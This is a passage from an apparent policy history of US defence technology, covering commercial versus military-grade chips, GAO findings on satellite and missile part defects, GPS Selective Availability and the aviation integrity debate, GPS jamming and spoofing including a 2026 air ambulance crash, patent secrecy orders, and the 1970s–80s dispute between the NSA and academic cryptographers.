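A contractor can try to raise a commercial chip to military standard by burning it in and testing it at extreme temperatures, a practice called upscreening. Biddle estimated that an upscreened simple logic chip would cost $3.83 in the worst case, including 25 cents for the chip itself, compared with $1.50 for a qualified ceramic one. His employer sold the ceramic chips, so his comparison may be biased. A stronger objection is technical: a complex processor needs a detailed test program to exercise its circuits, and manufacturers kept these programs secret. Extra handling can also damage good chips, and upscreening voids the warranty.

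### Commercial limits on test data

Buying commercial chips reduced the information that military engineers received. Military suppliers sent test results with each production lot and kept records for five years, according to Biddle. Commercial suppliers typically sent no test results and kept records for one year. Some commercial suppliers could trace a faulty part only to a batch of more than 100,000.

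Legal threats also discouraged publication. *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?* (McNally, 1997) describes a government organisation that tested commercial power converters and planned to put the results on the web, but withheld them because vendors of commercial hardware had threatened lawsuits over such disclosures. Biddle warned that anyone who published tests of chips beyond their rated limits faced the same risk. Commercial pressure, rather than classification, kept these results secret and made it harder for one programme to learn from another's failures.

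### Cancelled standards and borrowed wording

McNally, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had taught military acquisition, supported Perry's aim but called its implementation "overzealous". He says Army programme managers learned an unwritten rule that a programme with military specifications would not win approval. Some copied the text of a specification into their contracts without naming it. Others listed specifications "for guidance only", which left suppliers unsure what they had to do.

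The Pentagon also cancelled standards before industry had replacements. The Aerospace Industries Association was particularly concerned about standards that defined up to a third of the parts in most aircraft. One service might still allow a standard that another had banned, so a contractor could have to follow two sets of rules in the same factory.

The memorandum had allowed waivers, so McNally's complaint is mainly about how officials applied it. His evidence comes largely from interviews and his own experience, and *Acquisition Review Quarterly* labeled his 1998 version "Opinion". He also relied on Gentsch and colleagues, who had made the same criticism a year earlier, so the two accounts are not independent. Gentsch and colleagues add that the Pentagon soon took a more rational approach and reviewed standards individually, and that the Air Force and Navy issued service-wide waivers for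 some standards.

McNally credits the reform with early benefits, including more than $2 billion in reported savings and avoided costs, though other reforms contributed to that sum. One maintenance programme for the C-130 transport aircraft cut its military specifications and standards from 200 to five. He most sharply criticises the Pentagon for counting cancelled documents and projected savings without, as far as he knew, comparing the reliability of parts bought under the old and new rules, so nobody could then say whether the reform had made equipment less reliable.

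Gentsch and colleagues also note that the government had accepted liability for failures in products developed under military specifications, and that removing the specifications passed this liability to contractors. This gave contractors a stronger reason to test, but also a reason to charge more or avoid defence work.

### What caused the satellite and missile failures

By the 2000s defective parts had delayed several expensive satellites and disrupted missile programmes. SpaceNews reported that GAO partly blamed 1990s reforms that had reduced oversight. GAO's *Space and Missile Defense Acquisitions* (2011) criticises those reforms but identifies more ordinary direct causes.

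GAO reviewed 21 programmes, nine at the Pentagon and 12 at NASA, and found problems with defective parts or materials in all of them. Electronic parts accounted for 64.7% of the problems, materials for 20.6% and mechanical parts for 14.7%. GAO traced the problems to poor workmanship, uncontrolled manufacturing processes, contamination, bad design and weak management of suppliers.

On one Navy satellite programme, poor hand-soldering made a capacitor fail. To reduce scrap, a subcontractor for the Standard Missile 3 changed how it glued brackets to the rocket motor but did not test the new method, and the Missile Defense Agency had to recall 16 missiles. On another missile programme, workers built parts for two interceptors from titanium tubing that inspectors had rejected. A military standard might have prevented some of these errors, but none of them is evidence that a commercial chip was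 unsuitable.

The link to the reforms is indirect. For about three decades, a military quality standard had required contractors to document their processes and submit them to government representatives for approval. The 1990s reforms passed much of this responsibility to contractors, and the Pentagon cut its quality staff. With fewer people checking, a fault was more likely to go unnoticed until late testing, when it cost far more to fix. In the worst case, defective electronics failed after engineers had assembled a communications satellite, and the programme had to repeat a vacuum chamber test at a cost of about $250 million.

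GAO's evidence can't show how much the reforms contributed to these problems. GAO asked each programme to list its most serious parts problems, so finding some in all 21 is unsurprising. The agencies had not collected comparable figures for earlier decades, so nobody can tell whether defects became more common after 1994. Mergers among suppliers and the retirement of experienced engineers had weakened quality control in the same period. In an earlier analysis of 11 weapon systems, GAO also blamed contractors' engineering, manufacturing and supplier controls.

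### Standards rewritten and restored

The Pentagon kept its main chip specification but rewrote it. The older system had approved individual parts, while the new one, the Qualified Manufacturers List, certifies a company's manufacturing process and lets the company drop a test once it can demonstrate with data that the test adds nothing. In 1995 the Pentagon reclassified the underlying document as a performance specification, MIL-PRF-38535, so programmes could cite it under Perry's rules. By about 1997, 24 companies offered qualified ceramic chips, and six of them also offered plastic ones.

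Space and missile agencies went further and restored stricter controls. The Missile Defense Agency issued new quality requirements in 2006 and a parts plan in 2008. In 2009 the Air Force's space centre issued a standard for controlling parts, materials and processes. The Air Force had bought its GPS IIF satellites with relaxed specifications and limited oversight. For the next generation, GPS III, it required military standards and put more government staff in the contractor's plant. By 2011 GAO had found no significant parts problem on GPS III, but the programme had not yet reached the stage when such problems usually appear.

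Engineers who still need a commercial part can qualify it for one specific use. APL did this in the late 1990s for TIMED, a NASA science satellite whose data recorder needed more memory than military-grade chips could provide in the available space. Commercial parts made up 16% of the part types on the satellite's parts list. Moor and colleagues describe how APL chose a few suppliers, studied their reliability data and stored the parts dry. APL also X-rayed every plastic part and tested it electrically at the mission's temperature extremes. The harshest of these, −40 and 100°C, occurred during ground testing.

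APL then ran destructive tests on samples, exposing them to radiation, temperature cycling, humidity and long operation at high temperature, and dissected some. It also compared protective coatings. After 500 hours at 85°C and 85% humidity, only the chips coated with a plastic called Parylene still worked. According to the paper, a chip suitable for one position on a spacecraft may be unusable in another. APL did this work as the user of the chips, and the manufacturer did not have to change anything.

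### A customer with 1% of the market

The Pentagon's share of the world chip market fell from more than half in the mid-1960s to just under 1% by 2016, according to Radack, Cohen and colleagues (2016) in *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study*. The world market was worth about $333 billion a year in 2016, so military demand was still about $3 billion, but it was spread over many kinds of chip, each in small numbers.

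A modern factory moves silicon wafers in batches of 25. One batch can yield about 100,000 small chips, more than most military programmes need. A leading factory processes at least 30,000 wafers a month, so a military order might occupy less than a thousandth of its monthly capacity, but engineers would still have to prepare the design and reset machines. The companies that Radack and colleagues consulted were willing to serve the Pentagon, but not if it restricted their commercial business or demanded unusual oversight. Export controls were a particular obstacle because many of the companies' engineers were not US citizens.

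Biddle told military equipment makers, "Forget about influencing commercial suppliers". He wrote that chip makers usually ignored a request to correct a practice that broke only a military customer's rules. Commercial manufacturers did respond to environmental regulation, and European rules led them to largely abandon lead. Space programmes prohibit pure tin, which can grow tiny metal whiskers that short-circuit electronics, and ask for tin mixed with lead instead. Officials told GAO that this safer alloy had become harder and more expensive to buy.

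Military buyers are more likely to get what they need when a larger industry needs the same thing. In the 1990s, the toughest of the carmakers' three temperature grades was close to the military requirement, and chip makers had a strong incentive to meet that grade. The companies in the 2016 study suggested that the Pentagon combine its orders, act more like a commercial customer and develop joint standards with industries that also care about reliability and security, such as car manufacturing and finance.

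## GPS: deliberate error, civil aviation and shared control

The Pentagon had little influence over chip makers in the 1990s, but it owned and ran the Global Positioning System (GPS), on which civilian pilots, surveyors and truckers increasingly depended. GPS satellites broadcast radio signals that a receiver uses to calculate its position and the time. The armed forces designed the system for war, and for ten years they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate so that enemies couldn't exploit it. Civil aviation needed an accurate signal and a warning whenever the signal went wrong.

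### How GPS fixes a position

Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the exact time its signal left. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. The satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, so a signal takes at least roughly 0.07 seconds to reach the ground.

Three distances would fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and a clock error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error, *b*, as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite to solve for it. For a satellite at position (X, Y, Z), the measured distance ρ is:

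ρ = √[(x − X)² + (y − Y)² + (z − Z)²] + cb

Four satellites give four equations of this kind, enough to find the receiver's position (x, y, z) and its clock error.

The satellites transmit civil signals that anyone may use, and encrypted military signals that only receivers with the right codes can decrypt.

### What Reagan announced in 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once the system became operational, then expected in 1988. Many histories date civilian GPS from that announcement. The US government's list, *Major GPS Policy Documents*, still includes a 1983 decision to make GPS available to civilians.

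In a 2025 history of GPS policy, Weeden, an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, shows that civilian access came before President Reagan's statement. The April 1973 memo that set up the programme required designers to consider civilian needs. In 1978 government auditors found that GPS could greatly improve civil aviation, and Congress asked for a study of how to achieve this. The Defense Department announced a policy of civil access in 1981. No known directive followed Reagan's statement, and former officials could not recall any specific part of the programme that changed because of it.

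The statement changed no rule, but it still had political effects. Weeden thinks it probably accelerated existing plans for civil aviation, and several former officials said that people kept citing it in later disputes between agencies as the founding goal for civilian use. It became something like a norm that civilian agencies could hold the military to.

### The error in the civilian signal

On 25 March 1990 the military began adding an error to the civilian signal, a practice known as Selective Availability. Authorised users could remove the error, but it varied in a way that kept everyone else from quickly averaging it out. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, the military set the error to zero from September 1990 to July 1991 to support Operation Desert Storm, so it fought the campaign against Iraq without this protection.

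The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) compares the added error with natural errors. The figures below are typical errors in the measured distance to one satellite.

| Source of error | With Selective Availability (metres) | Without it (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0 |
| Ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere | 7.0 | 7.0 |
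| Satellite clock and orbit data | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Combined | 25.3 | 8.1 |

The combined figure is less than the sum because independent errors partly cancel. Engineers combine the errors by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. With Selective Availability, the squares add up to about 642, of which the deliberate error contributes 576, and the root is 25.3. Without it, they add up to about 66, and the root is 8.1.

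An error in distance becomes a larger error in position when the satellites are badly spread across the sky. The Council multiplied the distance errors, 25.3 metres with Selective Availability and 8.1 without, by a typical geometry factor of 2.0, which gives 50.6 and about 16 metres. It then doubled these results to get the radius that contains roughly 95% of positions, the usual measure of GPS accuracy. That radius is about 101 metres with Selective Availability and 32 without.

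The second figure was conservative. Recent measurements with the deliberate error switched off had shown accuracy of 5 to 10 metres, though this depended on the receiver and the state of the ionosphere.

### How the error hid faulty satellites

A pilot can allow for a known error of 100 metres. An undetected satellite fault is more dangerous, because the cockpit display may look normal while the aircraft drifts off course. Aviation engineers therefore require *integrity*, meaning a timely warning when pilots should not trust the signal.

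A receiver can provide some of this warning itself by comparing measurements from different satellites, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Four satellites always produce a position, even if one is faulty. A fifth provides a check, because all five measurements will agree only if none is badly wrong. With six, the receiver can identify a faulty satellite by leaving out each one in turn until the others agree.

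Selective Availability made measurements from healthy satellites disagree too, so faulty ones were harder to detect. In a simplified example, a receiver raises an alarm when a measurement is off by more than five times the normal error. Young Lee of the MITRE Corporation, who analysed the problem for the National Research Council, assumed a normal error for an ordinary civilian receiver of 33 metres with Selective Availability and 8.3 metres without it. The alarm thresholds would then be 165 metres and about 42 metres, so a satellite error of 150 metres would trigger a warning only without Selective Availability. Poor satellite geometry might multiply that error by four and put the aircraft 600 metres off course.

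That would be too far for a non-precision approach, in which the navigation system guides the pilot towards the runway but not down to it. The permitted error was 0.3 nautical miles, or 556 metres. Lowering the alarm threshold would not have solved the problem. Pilots soon ignore a device that often gives false alarms, so the aviation authorities also limited alarms to two per 1,000 hours.

Lee counted the check as available only when the satellites were placed well enough to meet a standard that included a 99.9% chance of catching a dangerous fault. The table gives Lee's results for non-precision approaches at six US cities, with 21 working satellites and data from the aircraft's altimeter.

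| Check | With Selective Availability | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that some satellite is faulty | 90.79% of the time | 99.10% |
| Longest gap in detection | 61 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Identifying which satellite is faulty | 80.89% of the time | 91.10% |
| Longest gap in identification | 126 minutes | 63 minutes |

Detecting that a satellite was faulty was enough if the aircraft carried another primary navigation system, because the pilot could switch to it. An aircraft that relied mainly on GPS also had to identify the faulty satellite so that it could keep navigating with the others. Removing the deliberate error would have cut the time when detection was unavailable to about a tenth, and the time when identification was unavailable to less than half.

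These results come from a model of satellite positions and do not show that Selective Availability caused an accident. Lee chose 21 satellites because the Pentagon guaranteed, with 98% probability, that at least that many would be working. With all 24 working, detection was available 99.84% of the time even with the added error. Removing the error would not have made GPS sufficient on its own, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted 99.999% availability for a primary system and receivers checking themselves would generally have fallen short.

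### One department corrects another

Civilian engineers found ways to cancel the error. In differential GPS, a ground station at a known location measures the error in the satellite signals and broadcasts corrections to nearby receivers. The error from Selective Availability changed so quickly that these corrections were soon out of date. The National Research Council assumed that the error accelerated by 0.004 metres per second squared and allowed the correction to drift by 0.2 metres. Since drift is half the acceleration times the square of the time, the station had to send a new correction every √(2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.004) = 10 seconds. Without Selective Availability, updates about a hundredth as often would have been enough.

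Civilians paid several hundred dollars extra for receivers that could use these corrections to remove the error their own government had added. Some also paid a private company for the correction service.

The Department of Transportation then proposed to remove the deliberate error for the whole country. Its Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) would broadcast corrections from satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator. Transportation officials thought accurate civil signals were critical to safer and more efficient flying. The Defense Department considered WAAS a threat to national security, presumably because an enemy could also use the corrections. Weeden points out that one federal agency was running a programme to undo another's.

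The military's concern was reasonable, but corrections were already making Selective Availability less effective. A well-equipped opponent near a correction station could avoid much of the deliberate error, while ordinary civilian users were still affected by it.

### Shared control from 1996 to 2004

The Clinton administration set up a working group in early 1995 to settle the dispute and issued the first national GPS policy after nearly a year of often contentious debate. The White House promised in March 1996 to keep the civilian service free of direct user fees and to end Selective Availability "within a decade". The delay gave the military time to develop "navigation warfare", which would deny satellite navigation to an enemy in one region without degrading it elsewhere.

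The policy also created a board co-chaired by the Departments of Defense and Transportation, so that civilian users would have an equal voice. The US GPS Industry Council welcomed the policy, telling FlightGlobal that foreign customers could "now make confident investment decisions".

President Clinton ended Selective Availability at midnight on 1 May 2000, about six years ahead of the deadline. He said in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that the Secretary of Defense had recommended the change, that threat assessments had found it would have minimal impact on national security, and that the military had shown it could deny GPS signals regionally. Civilian safety was one motive, but the Pentagon gave up Selective Availability only once it had a substitute. In 2007 the government decided to buy the GPS III satellites without the feature.

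Public technical details mattered as much to receiver makers as accuracy. The government developed public interface documents, which describe the civil signals so that manufacturers can build receivers, and performance standards, which specify how accurate and dependable the service should be. Weeden credits these documents and the end of Selective Availability with enabling rapid innovation in receivers. The wider boom in information technology happened at the same time, so the policy was not the only cause.

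Civilian agencies had an equal voice on the board, but the Defense Department kept complete control of the GPS budget, and the agencies complained that it moved slowly on decisions it disliked. Defense officials saw no reason to pay for features that only civilians wanted, and some called civilian users "free riders". The *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Policy* (2004) replaced the 1996 directive. It moved joint oversight up to the deputy secretaries of the two departments and explicitly provided for civilian funding of improvements that benefit civilians. The armed forces continued to operate the satellites.

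### What the civil signals still lack

By 2004 the US military also had to deal with Galileo, the European Union's rival system. The EU planned to put Galileo's protected government signal on the same frequencies as M-code, the new American military signal, so that the Pentagon could not jam one without jamming the other. In an agreement that year, the EU moved its signal so that it no longer directly overlapped M-code, and both sides agreed to make their civil signals work together. Other countries later aligned their systems too. A phone can now combine signals from several constellations to find its position faster and more accurately, and to detect when one system fails.

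The civil signals use the same or nearby frequency bands, especially one centred on 1,575.42 MHz, so that they can work together, while the military signals use other frequencies or signal shapes. An army can therefore jam every civil signal in an area and keep its own, but anyone else can jam the civil signals too. Weeden argues that the Pentagon's wish to deny GPS to enemies also gave it a reason not to protect the civil signals. That incentive is plausible, although Weeden doesn't cite a decision in which officials rejected protection for that reason.

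Civil GPS signals also lack authentication, a digital check that a signal came from the satellite. This leaves receivers open to *spoofing*, the broadcast of false signals that produce a wrong position or time. Jamming, by contrast, drowns out the real signals with noise. Galileo now lets users authenticate its data, according to Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026), while the United States is still planning a similar feature for GPS.

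A newer civil signal called L5, designed for safety-critical uses, has been in testing since 2014. In April 2026 Bruno Mediate of the US Space Force, which now runs GPS, reported that the satellites still marked L5 as "unhealthy", which warns receivers not to rely on it. Mediate's *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (2026) lists 20 satellites in orbit with the signal, four short of the 24 needed for full operation. Operators also need better monitoring to guarantee the signal's accuracy and integrity.

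Military priorities only partly explain the delay. L5 depended on a new ground control system called OCX, which the Space Force cancelled on 17 April 2026 after years of trouble (Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing 'insurmountable' challenges* (2026)). According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, OCX was also supposed to bring M-code into full operation. Its failure therefore set back the military's own signal too, which suggests poor programme management more than neglect of civilians.

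Export controls held back another defence, the controlled reception pattern antenna, which combines several small antennas to suppress signals from the direction of a jammer while still receiving the satellites' signals. Weeden wrote in 2025 that US export rules hindered sales of receivers with this kind of protection. Soon afterwards, revisions to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), effective 15 September 2025, removed many of these antennas and systems from the munitions list to make civil navigation more resilient. Some anti-jam systems remain on the list because of their military value, and the removed items may still fall under ordinary commercial export rules.

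Lifting the controls will not quickly change airliners, because a European standards group had only just begun to evaluate such antennas for aviation in early 2026. Civil safety rules also cause delays. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), says the technology in aircraft receivers is more than ten years old and blames the FAA's "onerous and conservative" certification process. Many of these receivers rely heavily on the single crowded band.

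### Jamming, spoofing and false alarms

Interference with satellite navigation has grown markedly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed 43 blocks of controlled airspace as the most affected in the week to 25 November 2026, and 49 over the previous 30 days. They stretched from Helsinki and Warsaw to Cairo, Delhi and Bangkok. EASA infers jamming when several aircraft in an area broadcast poor position data after sending good data earlier in the flight. To detect spoofing, it looks for physically impossible jumps in an aircraft's reported position.

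Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference, told Hunt that it affects about 900 flights a day. An industry group estimated more than 1,500 a day in 2024, but the two figures come from different organisations, so they can't establish a decline. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports in 2025 (142 a month) and 421 in the first two months of 2026 (about 210 a month), but two months are too few to establish a trend.

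Most of the interference comes from armed forces and allied groups trying to stop drones and missiles, but it also affects civilian aircraft. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) followed an appeal from ministers of 13 countries. It is meant to contain the threat for at least three years while engineers develop equipment that better resists interference.

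Spoofing can make an aircraft's terrain warning system dangerous. The system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a false position can trigger a "pull up" alert at a safe height. EASA has warned of pilots responding with a steep climb that they have not coordinated with air traffic control. Such a climb could take them towards another aircraft, but pilots who ignore a genuine alert could fly into a mountain.

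Ron Hay, president of the international federation of airline pilots' associations, fears that pilots will lose trust in these warnings. "It's becoming normalized," he told Hunt, and called this the true danger. Another pilot, who was not authorised to speak publicly, said crews sometimes silence the terrain alarm by switching it off. The FAA has warned that organisations and pilots may come to tolerate more risk, and that trust in cockpit systems is hard to regain.

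This directly concerns safety culture, although nobody quoted has measured how often crews ignore alarms. Hay had heard about spoofing from colleagues but had not encountered it, and did not think passengers needed to worry about their safety. Aleksi Kuosmanen, Finnair's chief flight instructor, said pilots were used to the interference and could manage it, but that the airline did not accept it as normal.

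EASA guidance now lets airlines stop reporting jamming that had no effect on safety, because the volume of reports had become a burden and most contained little new information. Airlines must still report any interference that affected safety, and the guidance asks them to report every case of spoofing. The change is a sensible way to save analysts' time, particularly as aircraft data can provide a more complete record of jamming. But a future fall in reports will not necessarily mean that there is less jamming.

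### Military tests in civilian airspace

The US military also jams GPS at home to train crews and test equipment. On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance crashed in the mountains of New Mexico during one of these exercises, killing all four people on board. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the US agency that investigates air accidents, gives this sequence:

- **About 12:00 a.m.** The crew told air traffic control that they had lost GPS. Three other aircraft also reported losing it.
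- **12:01** The controller asked a supervisor to have the military stop jamming.
- **About 12:05** The supervisor contacted the military, and the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to normal by 12:08.
- **12:08** The crew reported that they could see Ruidoso, their destination, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight.
- **About 12:10** The supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming.
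- **12:15** The aircraft hit high ground between it and the airport, on a night with no moonlight.

The NTSB has not determined a cause. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the AP in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that losing GPS should not result in losing an aircraft, "so there's got to be more to it than that". The crew had received a notice of the jamming, but at 10,000 feet it covered everything within 240 nautical miles of the test site, so a crew based there could hardly avoid the area.

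Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, thinks the aircraft probably encountered "cover jamming". Some tests there involve spoofing, so the Army placed strong jammers around the edge of the range to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civilian aircraft. This protects integrity, because a pilot is usually safer with no position than with a false one, but it also blocks GPS for aircraft that the spoofing might never have reached.

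AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* reports that the US pilots' association has pressed the FAA since 2019 to reduce the effects of military jamming and make pilots more aware of it, and that notices about the jamming have been inconsistent. Two months after the crash, the Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) told federal fire and forestry crews that tests were becoming more frequent because interference was increasing worldwide. It advised pilots to tell air traffic control at once if losing GPS endangered them, since controllers could ask the military to stop the test. It also warned drone operators that jamming could disable autonomous navigation, obstacle avoidance and the automatic return home.

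## Secrecy orders, cryptography and the freedom to publish

The US government published the details of its civil GPS signals so that anyone could build a receiver. It can also forbid inventors to describe their inventions, even ones they developed with private money. In 1948, Bell Labs feared that the government would restrict the transistor in this way. Such restrictions can make people safer by keeping dangerous knowledge from attackers, but they also keep it from outside engineers who might have found a fault.

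### How a secrecy order works

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for telling the public how the invention works. A secrecy order suspends this exchange. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows potentially sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head thinks publication would be "detrimental to the national security", the commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Inventors who disclose the invention anyway can lose their rights to it and may be fined or imprisoned.

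A secrecy order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. The US patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports, another protects classified data, and a general order covers everything else. The table uses patent office figures from Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | In effect at year end |
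|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

Over the five years, agencies imposed 674 orders and lifted 81. New orders nearly tripled to 356 in 2024, and the Navy and Air Force requested 281 of them. The figures do not identify the technologies, so they can't show whether AI or drones contributed to the rise. Most orders cover inventions that the government paid for, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

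A secrecy order can outlast the reason for it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes radar-absorbing tiles that a Michigan company, Conductron, made for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, after Conductron pointed out commercial uses for them in antenna design, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained until February 1975. The committee also found that inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders.

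### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, on roughly one in 25 patent filings. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and other technologies. The government cancelled nearly all of them at once at the end of November 1945, which later allowed Gross (2022) to study their effects in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

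Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He excluded the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war. He measured later invention by counting citations, the references in later patents to earlier, closely related ones. He could not simply compare secret patents with the rest, because reviewers had picked out the more important inventions. On average, secret patents received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

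He compared long secrecy with short secrecy instead. An order could keep an invention secret for five years if the inventor applied for a patent in 1940, but for only a few months if the inventor applied in mid-1945. Suppose, using invented figures, that later patents cited 50% of the secret patents from 1940 and 55% of other patents from the same year and field, and that the figures for 1945 were 60% and 55%. The secret patents would be 5 points below the others in 1940 and 5 points above them in 1945, which would suggest that longer secrecy reduced the share cited by 10 points.

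This method assumes that reviewers applied the same standard throughout the war. They ordered secrecy for about 25% of the applications they evaluated in 1941 and 40% in 1945, so they may have become less selective. If so, the later secret patents were probably less important, and Gross's estimate of the harm is too low.

Across all firms, Gross found no significant effect on whether later patents cited a secret one. Among applicants that had no contract with the government's wartime research office, however, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Contractors showed no such difference, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The gap was clearest in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed further invention rather than prevented it.

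Firms that received secrecy orders at high rates were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without a government customer. Some may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets, which don't appear in patent records.

Gross studied commercial use by searching the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed were in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

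The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Until 1945, new terms from secret patents were no more common in books than other new terms from wartime patents, but they became markedly more common once the orders ended. Foreign spies may still have learned about the inventions, and ordinary classification also protected many wartime projects.

Gross measured invention and sales, not accidents, so his study can't show that secrecy made any product less safe. But if fewer outsiders built on a secret invention, fewer could have noticed its faults.

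### The dispute over academic cryptography

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping messages secret and checking who sent them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government, had the field largely to itself until university researchers began publishing powerful new methods in the 1970s.

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineering society, warning that papers at its forthcoming symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the symposium went ahead, although some students had their supervisors present their papers to secure legal backing from their universities. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted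 on his own initiative.

The NSA was responsible for two secrecy orders the following year. One covered an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, later called this order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. The other covered a cheap voice scrambler. Inman's reviewers disagreed about it, and he chose secrecy, explaining that "we should err on the side of national security". After public protests, the government lifted both orders within months. The dispute also improved the agency's checks, because Inman had a higher-level committee review future requests.

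Inman wanted more power than patent and export law gave him. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, he sought authority like the Atomic Energy Commission's power to classify private research. The government feared that open publication would help foreign governments adopt codes the NSA could not break, and would expose weaknesses in American codes. Some encryption equipment had been in service since shortly after the Second World War, and new theoretical results could shorten its life. Wallerstein points out that too much secrecy could also harm national security, because businesses needed strong encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage.

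The dispute spread to research grants in August 1980. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his cryptography project. Inman then called Adleman to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman said he would not accept its money "in the present climate", and wondered what would happen if the agency tried to classify his results and he refused. His colleague Ronald Rivest feared that the NSA was stretching the definition of cryptography to cover basic computer science.

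The NSF did fund Adleman's proposal that December, on the condition that he let the foundation review any results that might need classification and hold back publication for up to 60 days during the review. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest's grant. MIT considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

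A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted, and an author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-person committee. Neither authors nor publishers had to comply.

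Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. His fear of compulsory review was reasonable. According to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982), Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily.

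By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. This suggests that few papers posed a problem, but researchers who expected an objection could have chosen not to submit theirs. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published. The review system also suited an unusually small field, with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and one expert agency to read them.

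### Classification as the normal means of control

The wider argument was about Soviet access to American science. The Pentagon and the NSF sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities or open publication. The panel recommended "security by accomplishment" (quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Behind Closed Doors*, 1982), which meant staying ahead through research that depended on free communication.

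President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the agency must use classification, and it must decide whether to classify before it awards the grant.

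A university can then refuse a classified project before anyone starts work. The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* reported that the directive also appeared to target informal labels such as "sensitive", which officials had used to keep foreigners away from unclassified research. The directive seems to rule out a clause like the one in Adleman's grant too, at least for unclassified results.

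The directive has an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which the commentary *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* calls a loophole. Export control law is the most important example. Export rules restrict technical information on certain lists but exempt fundamental research (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The Defense Department has since reaffirmed NSDD-189, again with an exception for other laws, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

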